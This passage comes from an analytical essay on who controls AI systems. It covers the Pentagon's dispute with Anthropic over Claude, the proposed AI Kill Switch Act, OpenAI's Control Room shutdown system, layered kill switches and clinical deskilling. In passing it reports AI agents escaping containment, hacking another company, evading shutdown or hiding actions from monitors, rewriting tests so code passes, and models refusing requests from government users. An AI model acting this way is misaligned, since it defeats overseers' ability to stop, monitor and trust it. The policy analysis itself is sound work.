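A buyer can reasonably trust a supplier less after a bitter quarrel, and the obvious response is to buy from someone else. Lin said the Pentagon was free to do that, and Amodei had offered to help. Hegseth's ban on contractors using Claude went much further, since it would have forced a company that made boots for the army to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

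Michael had a better argument about one of Anthropic's proposals. By his account, the company's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin rightly treated this as an offer to relax the rules, but it would also have let an Anthropic executive decide, during an operation, whether the military could use Claude in a particular way. This is the closest Anthropic came to asking for a say in operations, though refusing permission wouldn't have switched anything off.

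Anthropic could still withhold its future models. Michael himself said the leading AI company changes every month, maybe every week, so a military that kept an old copy of Claude would gradually fall behind its rivals. That gave Anthropic some leverage, but the Pentagon had time to find another supplier before it felt the loss.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged the labels in two courts. On August 27 Lin ruled in its favour on nearly all its claims. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that it was aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had also not considered milder measures, though the law required him to. Lin found that he and Trump had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly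 criticising the government, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before they acted.

Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would have wanted a deal with a likely saboteur. Lin also thought it inconsistent of Hegseth to threaten to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and then call it a danger. This point seems weaker, because depending on a hostile supplier is itself a reason to fear it.

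On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label, two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law. Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes him describing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

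Katsas and Rao also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. In their view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulating AI. They found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. They left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

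Katsas's worry applies even without a kill switch, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks may refuse at a bad moment without anyone at the company intervening at the time. Deleting the two restrictions from the contract wouldn't necessarily change this, because the contract and the training are separate. But Lin describes only one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version for national security work, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A refusal is also much narrower than a shutdown, since a model that won't help plan mass surveillance can still summarise a report on enemy supply lines.

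Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The summary there says she argued that Anthropic did fit it, but this was the majority's view, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not".

The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the label while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets "vital AI technology" during a war. Dependence helped the Pentagon here, because the technology's importance made the judges less willing to interfere with how the Pentagon chose its suppliers.

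Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November. Seventeen former national security officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They argued that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour, and that no other court could revisit the ruling. Until the court acts, the label keeps Claude out of military systems, while Lin's ruling blocks both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

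### Whether control passed to Anthropic

For about two years, the Pentagon worked within the conditions Anthropic had set on what it supplied. But the Pentagon had agreed to those conditions and, by Lin's account, hadn't considered them a security risk. When the Pentagon began to resist, Anthropic couldn't make it accept the two restrictions, so by Emerson's test the company had little power over it.

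The lack of a kill switch helps to explain why. Suppose the Pentagon would have lost 100 if Claude had vanished overnight, 15 by replacing it over six months, and 20 by living with the restrictions. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off, it could have threatened to do so, and the Pentagon should have accepted the restrictions if it believed the threat. But Anthropic could only decline to supply more, and the installed copies would keep working while the replacements arrived. The Pentagon therefore did better to leave and lose 15 than to stay and lose 20. Amodei's offer to help with the move would have made leaving even easier, and a company trying to exploit the Pentagon's dependence would be unlikely to make that offer.

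The government's threat didn't work either. Anthropic feared that the label and the bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the contract's value, but it still refused to sign. Hegseth could punish the company but couldn't get Claude on his terms. Each side could block a deal, so both had only negative control. Anthropic had a veto over its own participation, though Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

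So dependence weakened the Pentagon's control over Claude for some months but didn't reverse it. The Pentagon could have switched the model off on any day, but it would have lost too much by doing so before a replacement was ready. Throughout, the Pentagon and Anthropic shared control over what Claude would do. Military staff chose what to ask it and what to do with the answers, while only Anthropic could retrain it to respond differently.

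The result might have been different if other companies had insisted on the same restrictions. Hegseth had told Anthropic that its competitors never raised such concerns. Yet OpenAI, which at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, hurriedly added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its staff, according to Scientific American. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in support of Anthropic. If all the leading developers refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have no better alternative, and the developers would have the kind of power that Emerson saw in trade unions. The label makes this less likely, because it shows other developers how much they could lose by refusing. The former officials who backed Anthropic called the label a warning to other contractors.

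Claude took no part in the bargaining. When its training led it to refuse a request, it wasn't demanding anything in exchange. The Pentagon depended on Claude, but Anthropic set the conditions, and the government punished Anthropic.

Replacing Claude didn't end the government's need for Anthropic. The company announced its Mythos model on April 7, about a month after the label took effect, and ten days later Amodei was at the White House discussing how they might work together on it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos around then, two months before the export order. Officials could replace the Claude models they already had, but Anthropic regained some leverage whenever it built something its competitors couldn't yet match.

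## The AI Kill Switch Act and what a legal off switch requires

When the US government forced Fable offline in June 2026, it relied on an export law that Congress hadn't written for switching off AI models. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a law for that purpose, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917).

The sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, the sponsors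 will have to reintroduce it.

### Who would need a switch, and when officials could use it

The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) apply only to companies that meet two conditions. First, the computing power used to develop the company's AI system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Second, the company must offer the system to others, usually over the internet, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

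Read literally, the revenue test leaves out the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. The bill would not have covered it for the rest of 2026 unless officials treated all versions of Claude as one technology. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule every year.

The department, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have 90 days after the bill became law to require each covered company to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. Companies would have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

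One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others require no damage, only that a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down or hides a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it. This seems sensible, since a machine that has learned to evade its off switch is dangerous before it has hurt anyone.

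The bill also counts any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This definition is very broad. If a programmer tells an agent to fix faulty code and the agent rewrites the test so that the code passes, an official who reads the definition literally could call that a loss of control, because nobody intended that goal.

The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model the company hadn't released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which an agent attacking another company has arguably left, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Even without that exclusion, the bill may not cover an unreleased model. A simpler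 rule would exempt only what stays inside the test.

The secretary of homeland security could issue an order only after a covered incident had occurred, and would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order could require the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The flaw that Amazon's researchers found in Fable probably wouldn't have qualified, because they found it by testing and nobody had shown that it had caused any harm.

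A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Its customers would have no right of appeal under the bill, although they might lose more than the company would.

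A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and one that broke the other rules up to $2 million a day. A model that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day, so its owner would rather switch it off than pay $20 million. But a company that made $18 billion a year from a model would take in about $49 million a day, and might lose less by paying. The penalty is therefore weakest against the companies whose models people use most. The government could still seek a court order to comply, which is harder to treat as a business expense.

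### Stopping a model without destroying it

Three clauses of the bill bear on the claim that whoever can destroy a thing controls it. The first requires a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and the records of what it did. The secretary could therefore halt a model but not have it destroyed, and so would not control it by Paul Atreides's maxim. Such a halt would also fail to meet Kurka's requirement that an off switch be irreversible.

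Preserving the weights makes the shutdown power more useful. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one purpose of keeping records is to learn from failures. Officials can also act on weaker evidence if they can undo a mistake. Suppose an alarm has a 20% chance of being genuine, and a genuine incident would cause a loss of 100. Stopping the model then prevents a loss of 20 on average. If a week's halt would lose 10, the secretary should order it. If stopping the model meant destroying it, at a loss of 60, the secretary should wait for better evidence, at the risk of acting too late.

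Preserving the weights means someone could steal them or quietly restart the model. The bill addresses part of this problem by requiring the department to verify, through an audit or inspection, that the company has complied.

The second clause requires the department, when it writes its rules, to consider the risk that stopping a model "could disrupt critical infrastructure", such as electricity or water. This puts the standard reply to the destruction claim into the bill, but only for the rules. When the secretary gives an emergency order, the action must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't mention what the order itself might disrupt. A careful secretary would consider that anyway, though one more sentence in the bill would require it.

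The third clause requires the department to consider whether companies must be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, much as Fable's users went back to older Claude models in June. This is the best idea in the bill because it would make the other powers usable, just as the temporary crew made the warehouse owner's power usable.

However, the clause puts the burden on the AI company, but its customers need the fallback. Anthropic can keep an old model ready, but it can't make a water company check that its software still works with that model, or keep employing people who remember how to run the pumps by hand. The old version may also have the same fault as the new one. The department has to consider the requirement, but it doesn't have to adopt it or make anyone test the backup.

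The same part of the bill lists milder measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities and suspending it. Together with shutdown, a move to a backup and leaving the model alone, these give officials six options instead of two. By Ashby's measure, that raises variety from one bit to about 2.6, so officials could match their response to more kinds of incident. Disabling a capability comes close to steering because the model keeps running without the dangerous part, though only the developer could retrain it.

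### From one chip to a data centre

The company that developed or owns an AI model isn't always the only one that can stop it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which somebody could intervene, from the chips and buildings that run a model to the software and networks through which it acts. The paper uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever can physically or technically carry out a shutdown at a given level. For instance, a cloud company might be able to disconnect the chips, and an internet provider might be able to block the traffic.

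Each level has narrow and broad switches. An engineer can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network operator can block one internet address or cut the links between many. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, restricting that person's access may be enough. If an agent has escaped its developer's computers without the developer noticing, several owners may have to act together, which would disrupt everyone else more.

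To stop an incident, an official therefore has to find out where it is coming from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who holds that switch, and how to reach them. Somebody then has to check that the switch worked. The director has the same problem with the night guard, except that here the official may not know which of several switch holders to call.

The bill would give the secretary authority over only some of these owners. It covers companies that sell access to expensive AI systems, but not companies that only rent out the building or carry the data. The *Washington Examiner*'s *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people in charge, a scene it compares to science fiction. If that happened, the secretary could order the developer to shut the model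 down, but the developer couldn't obey. The landlord could cut the electricity without a password, but the bill wouldn't let the secretary order it to.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists controls that would work at this lower level. Governments could decide which data centres need watching, then use switches in the chips, limits on the connections between chips, or outside measurements of what kind of work the chips are doing. These controls would work on models whose developers can't or won't stop them, but they would intrude much more on private business than H.R. 9917 does.

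### OpenAI's thirty-five seconds

OpenAI already has a working fast off switch, which it built after a slower one failed. In September 2026, one of its research models escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in a network filter. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed, and *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) describes an alert that didn't lead to the expected stop.

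OpenAI built a central system, called Control Room, that tracks every job in which its researchers run a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The engineers designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats stopping models as one of several safeguards, along with isolating them during research and monitoring their behaviour.

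The 35 seconds start only after a person or program decides to stop the job. Alex Goryachev (2026) reports that in early September OpenAI gave its staff 30 minutes to verify an alert. If verification still took that long, it would take about fifty times as long as the shutdown itself. OpenAI's stated goal was to make shutdown fully automatic, which would remove the 30-minute wait, but every false alarm would then stop a job before anyone had checked it.

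False alarms are tolerable here because little else depends on the jobs. If Control Room stops an experiment by mistake, researchers lose some time and computing power. A hospital that used the same design would lose its AI system whenever the switch broke, so the safest setting for OpenAI's researchers could be dangerous for patients. Control Room is good evidence that a company can build a fast switch for its own research, but much weaker evidence that anyone could tolerate the consequences of using one on a model that millions of people rely on.

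### What could go wrong with a mandated switch

The campaign group ControlAI argues for a government switch in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*. If one company noticed a serious problem in another's system, it might take hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A regulator with evidence of an emergency at several companies would have no quick way to stop them all. H.R. 9917 would remove the need for persuasion, since companies would have to obey first and argue later. It would do less to help reach the right people, unless officials worked out the contacts beforehand.

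*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, gives most of the arguments against the bill. It warns that agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems, and that the bill would build a point of failure into all of them. The collateral damage could be severe, but the point of failure already exists. Anthropic took Fable away from everyone in an evening without any such law, and a power cut or a bankruptcy could do the same. A water company's vulnerability comes from relying on one remote supplier with nothing to fall back on. The bill raises the risk somewhat by adding another person who can order the shutdown, but its clause about backups could lower the risk by more if the department took it seriously.

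Attackers might also seize the switch. CyberScoop gives the example of the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government a way in. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. CyberScoop concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because an AI kill switch puts the service at risk rather than people's secrets.

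A bigger difference is that H.R. 9917 requires the company to keep an off switch, not to give the government a remote connection to it. Anyone who runs a service on their own servers can already stop it, and so can an attacker who gains control of those servers. But a faster, more central switch is a more tempting target, so a company would need to guard it at least as well as the weights. The Clipper comparison fits switches inside chips much better, because the chips are in customers' buildings all over the world and someone would need remote access to them.

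The bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it would do little about a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. If thieves copied the weights of a hosted model, stopping the original wouldn't stop the copy. Lieu has been fairly open about the bill's focus, telling CNBC in August that Congress had to act this year because "advanced closed-weight models", whose makers don't release the weights, were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

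A switch that misses some copies can still be worth having, just as a shop's fire extinguisher is worth having even though it can't put out a forest fire. The most capable models also need many specialised chips, which makes a stolen copy harder to hide than an ordinary computer virus. But the objection is stronger if a machine tries to escape, and people shouldn't rely on the bill in that case. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

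### Who should give the order

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill does specify that the secretary of homeland security would decide, that the order would apply to a covered company's system, and that an incident would have to come first. But its broad definition of lost control leaves much of the question of when a shutdown is justified to the secretary.

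A government could abuse this discretion to punish a company it disliked, and the export order and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic make that a realistic worry. H.R. 9917 would still be an improvement on the June letter, because the secretary would have to identify an incident, consult two other officials, keep the response in proportion and report to Congress. Republicans in Pettit's sense would want this kind of outside check.

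The bill's checks are weaker than they look. The first appeal goes to the official who gave the order, and a company that waited the full 48 hours to file it could spend a week offline before the secretary's silence counted as a refusal. A court might take much longer. The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's existing powers in place, so an administration that couldn't find a covered incident could send another export letter instead. For the new procedure to protect anyone, Congress would need to limit that older power too.

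Foreign users have the most reason to worry, since they can't vote for the people who hold the switch. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (2024), Castro objected to proposals for switches in AI chips, partly because they would raise chipmakers' costs and partly because users would fear that the US government could shut down their computing on its own. The June order gave users good reason for that fear, even without a new switch. An article on the legal site Lawfare describes one response, a proposed European law that would sort cloud and AI services into four levels, with the highest free of interference from countries outside the EU. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for their more sensitive work. If this leads agencies to replace American suppliers, an American off switch will control less of their computing.

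On September 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order that could lead to a kill switch requirement, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026). He had vetoed a bill containing the same idea two years earlier, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order begins the design work by asking experts for further recommendations, but it doesn't yet require any company to have a switch. A state rule could have a wide effect, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The British government has refused to adopt a kill switch. A British switch could cut off users in Britain, but it couldn't stop an American model from running in the United States.

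The European Union's AI Act gives an off switch to the people who oversee a system, rather than to a government official. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as some that screen job applicants or help to run gas and water supplies, to design them so that these people can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Because they work with the system and can see what it is doing, they are better placed than an official to notice a fault in one workplace, but they couldn't stop the same model everywhere else. For that, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it.

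Article 14 also requires the system to halt in a safe state. H.R. 9917 has no such requirement, though one would help with machines that nobody can safely switch off, like the aircraft in flight. Software that manages a town's gas supply, for example, would have to leave the valves in a safe position before it stopped. Engineers can't add that during an emergency, so they have to decide what counts as a safe stop while the system is still working properly.

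## Doctors and institutions that lose the ability to work without AI

When an AI system halts safely, its work still has to be done. H.R. 9917 mentions backup systems and older versions of a model as fallbacks. The people who did the work before the AI could also take over, but only if they can still do it. A 2025 study of Polish doctors suggested that some skills may decline within months.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

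In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, mainly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark possible growths. Across 20 randomised trials, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by about eight percentage points.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who use this software perform without it. Four Polish centres had introduced it in late 2021 for a trial that randomly chose which days it was switched on. The researchers used past records to compare examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations done with the software off in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre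 after the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The fall in detection matters because patients of endoscopists with low detection rates are more likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly small growths. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that many of the extra growths found with the software are also small, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancer.

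### Why the cause is uncertain

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the detection rate. A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist said that his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. That is reasonable for one doctor with about 34 examinations, but across all the doctors, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed less than 1% of the time.

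Something probably changed that winter, but it may not have been the doctors' skill. Every doctor got the software at about the same time, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other events. In a randomised experiment, only some doctors would have got it, and other events would have affected both groups.

Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. After Budzyń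 and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period than in the first. But they couldn't adjust for tiredness and had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, at one of them from about 40% to 28%. If those centres' autumn rates were unusually high by chance, they would have dropped back in the winter with or without AI.

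The results from AI-on days give another reason for doubt. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. If AI had harmed only their unaided performance, the rate on AI-on days should have matched or beaten the old one. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered detection on all days, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because they compared it with the unaided performance of doctors whom it had already made worse. The figures fit either explanation, and the drop is small enough to be chance.

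A Norwegian study published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from the starting one.

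Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper offers a way to reconcile them. The Polish doctors were tested without AI while still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss may fade after doctors stop using the software. That is reassuring for a hospital that plans to give up AI, but less so for one whose software fails unexpectedly, because its doctors would be in the Polish doctors' position. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a real loss, since its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

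*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews research on AI and clinical reasoning. It found direct evidence of deskilling (the loss of skill through reliance on a tool) only in the Polish study. Deskilling among endoscopists is therefore plausible but unproven, and the Norwegian study suggests it may not last.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mostly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation might leave people unable to take over. Designers automate whatever they can, she wrote, and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, and their skills fade without use. Handling an emergency takes more skill than routine work, because something has already gone wrong. It also takes an up-to-date picture of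 what the plant is doing, which an operator who has just rushed to the controls hasn't had time to form.

Operators get little practice at taking over from a machine that rarely breaks down, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. She also warned that the problem can stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automatic plant have usually run it by hand and rely on that experience, which their successors won't have. By the same reasoning, the doctors to worry about most are trainees who have never done a colonoscopy without AI, and the Polish study included none.

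Her account fits the Polish result less well than it appears to, because those doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI and so had plenty of practice. A change in attention seems a better explanation, if AI was responsible at all. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. A doctor who kept that habit when the software was off would do worse almost at once, but could recover soon after it was removed. That would also explain the Norwegian result.

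Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published reply with the same title as the Polish study, add that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job, such as checking that they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and think it is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

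Bainbridge's argument fits airline pilots better. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, in their reply to the letters, cite research showing that heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying. A long-haul pilot may land only a few times a month and fly most of the route on autopilot, so lost practice is a much more likely cause than it was in the Polish clinics.

### From convenience to an off switch nobody can afford

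The fear that a whole society could become unable to stop its machines is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a remote country has destroyed every machine less than 271 years old because a scholar persuaded its people that machines were evolving and would come to rule them. The scholar argues that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and that people already depend on machines so completely that they would die out within weeks if they lost all of them and the knowledge to make more.

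Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a similar passage to a wide audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). According to the passage, people will let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until people depend on them so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and was dismayed to learn that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought the argument deserved an answer.

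*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes more fully how this might happen. At first AI systems write emails and do office chores. Companies that rely on them more outpace the rest, which then have to follow. The systems go on to run projects, departments and supply chains, and business becomes so fast and complicated that only more AI can keep up. Meanwhile people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Switching the systems off becomes too disruptive, as it already is for a power grid, and armies can't give up AI without being outmatched. Each step looks sensible by itself, so control passes to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over.

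Competition can also lead firms to drop fallbacks that are worth keeping. Suppose a haulage firm plans its routes with AI but pays £30,000 a year to keep two human planners in practice. Each year there is a 2% chance that the AI will fail for a week, which would cost the firm £1 million without the planners and £200,000 with them. The planners therefore save the firm £16,000 a year on average, and a rival that dismisses its planners can charge less. But if the planners would also save the shops and hospitals that depend on the deliveries £1.6 million in a failure, they are worth £48,000 a year to everyone together. The firm still has a reason to dismiss them, and when it does, it also loses its best means of switching the AI off on purpose.

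Hendrycks and colleagues explain convincingly how control weakens, but their argument doesn't show that it reverses, as they conclude when they say people end up "leaving effective control in the hands of AIs". They compare dependence on AI to dependence on a power grid, but a power grid is not in charge of the town it supplies.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation that depends on an AI system can lose some control over it while keeping the authority to stop it. They don't think this is inevitable, because independent backups, people who still know the work and rehearsed changeovers would all make the system easier to stop. They consider the practical ability to take the work back more important than the right to do so.

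In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use a safety engineering model that treats a system as a loop in which a controller gets information from sensors and acts on a process through some mechanism, such as a kill switch. One failure they list is that the people in charge see that they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to, like the warehouse owner who had a working switch but never pressed it.

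Barrett and colleagues also distinguish several reasons for this unwillingness. A company may fear losing revenue, or a public service may be unable to run without the system. Investors may press to keep it on. Managers who have staked their reputations on a project may not admit that it has gone wrong. A fallback helps with only some of these problems. For example, a backup crew can keep a hospital running, but it won't make managers more willing to admit a mistake.

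*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and has to worry that they might refuse to cooperate. If AI did their work, governments and companies could ignore most people more safely. Emerson's equation also implies that citizens lose power over a state when it finds a substitute for them, even if they have never used AI themselves.

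Governments that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes. Many of them are unusually undemocratic, though political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, keeping up doctors' skills won't be enough. A hospital whose doctors could all work well without AI might still employ fewer of them and listen to them less. Most people would then have lost control, but at first it would have passed to whoever ran the AI. Kulveit and colleagues need further steps to show that those people would lose it too.

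### Why electricity doesn't rule anyone

People in rich countries depend on electricity so heavily that a long national blackout would kill many of them. Yet they face no demands from the grid, just as Zion's people face none from their air plant. Engineers could never safely turn off the whole supply, but they can adjust it from minute to minute.

Energy suppliers sometimes make demands. In April 2022 the Russian state company Gazprom cut off gas to Poland and Bulgaria after they refused to pay under a new scheme involving roubles. This attempt to reverse control through dependence failed. Poland had gas in storage and could buy more elsewhere, so it kept refusing.

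Competition among AI suppliers can protect a customer in the same way, as it did when the Pentagon replaced Claude, but only against losing one supplier. A hospital that can choose among five brands of colonoscopy software can switch if one company doubles its price. Having that choice doesn't help if a cyber-attack shuts down the hospital's network and none of its doctors can work without the software.

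The comparison with electricity also understates the risk in one respect. A power station doesn't decide which patients to treat or which suppliers to pay, but an AI system may. If an institution's managers can no longer tell a good decision from a bad one, they will approve whatever the system proposes. They will then be unable to steer it as well as unable to switch it off, whereas people can still steer the grid. This is the strongest form of the worry in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and cheap, reliable AI from many competing suppliers wouldn't remove it.

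### Keeping a fallback alive

American hospitals start their emergency generators every month and run them for half an hour, and people need drills too. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that was impractical, giving them regular practice on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of "AI-off practice" for doctors, either in routine work or in simulation, and want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately.

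Measuring how well doctors work without AI may matter more than having them practise without it. The Polish centres already had AI-off days, and the detection rate on those days still fell. If AI caused the fall, switching it off now and then was not enough to prevent it. A hospital that tracked detection rates with and without AI would at least notice a fall and could retrain its doctors. Mori told Scientific American that there was not yet an established solution to deskilling, but Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are already adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment.

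If the software raises detection by eight percentage points, then for every 100 real patients examined during AI-off drills, about eight would leave with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find. Simulators avoid this, though they are less realistic. Drills are also easy to cancel. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations tend to relax their precautions after a period without accidents, even if they have only been lucky. If Bainbridge is right, operators are most out of practice during such a period.

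A drill should also resemble the failure it prepares for. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a backup must be independent of whatever has gone wrong. The haulage firm's planners would be of little use in a cyber-attack if their maps and customer lists were on the same servers as the AI.

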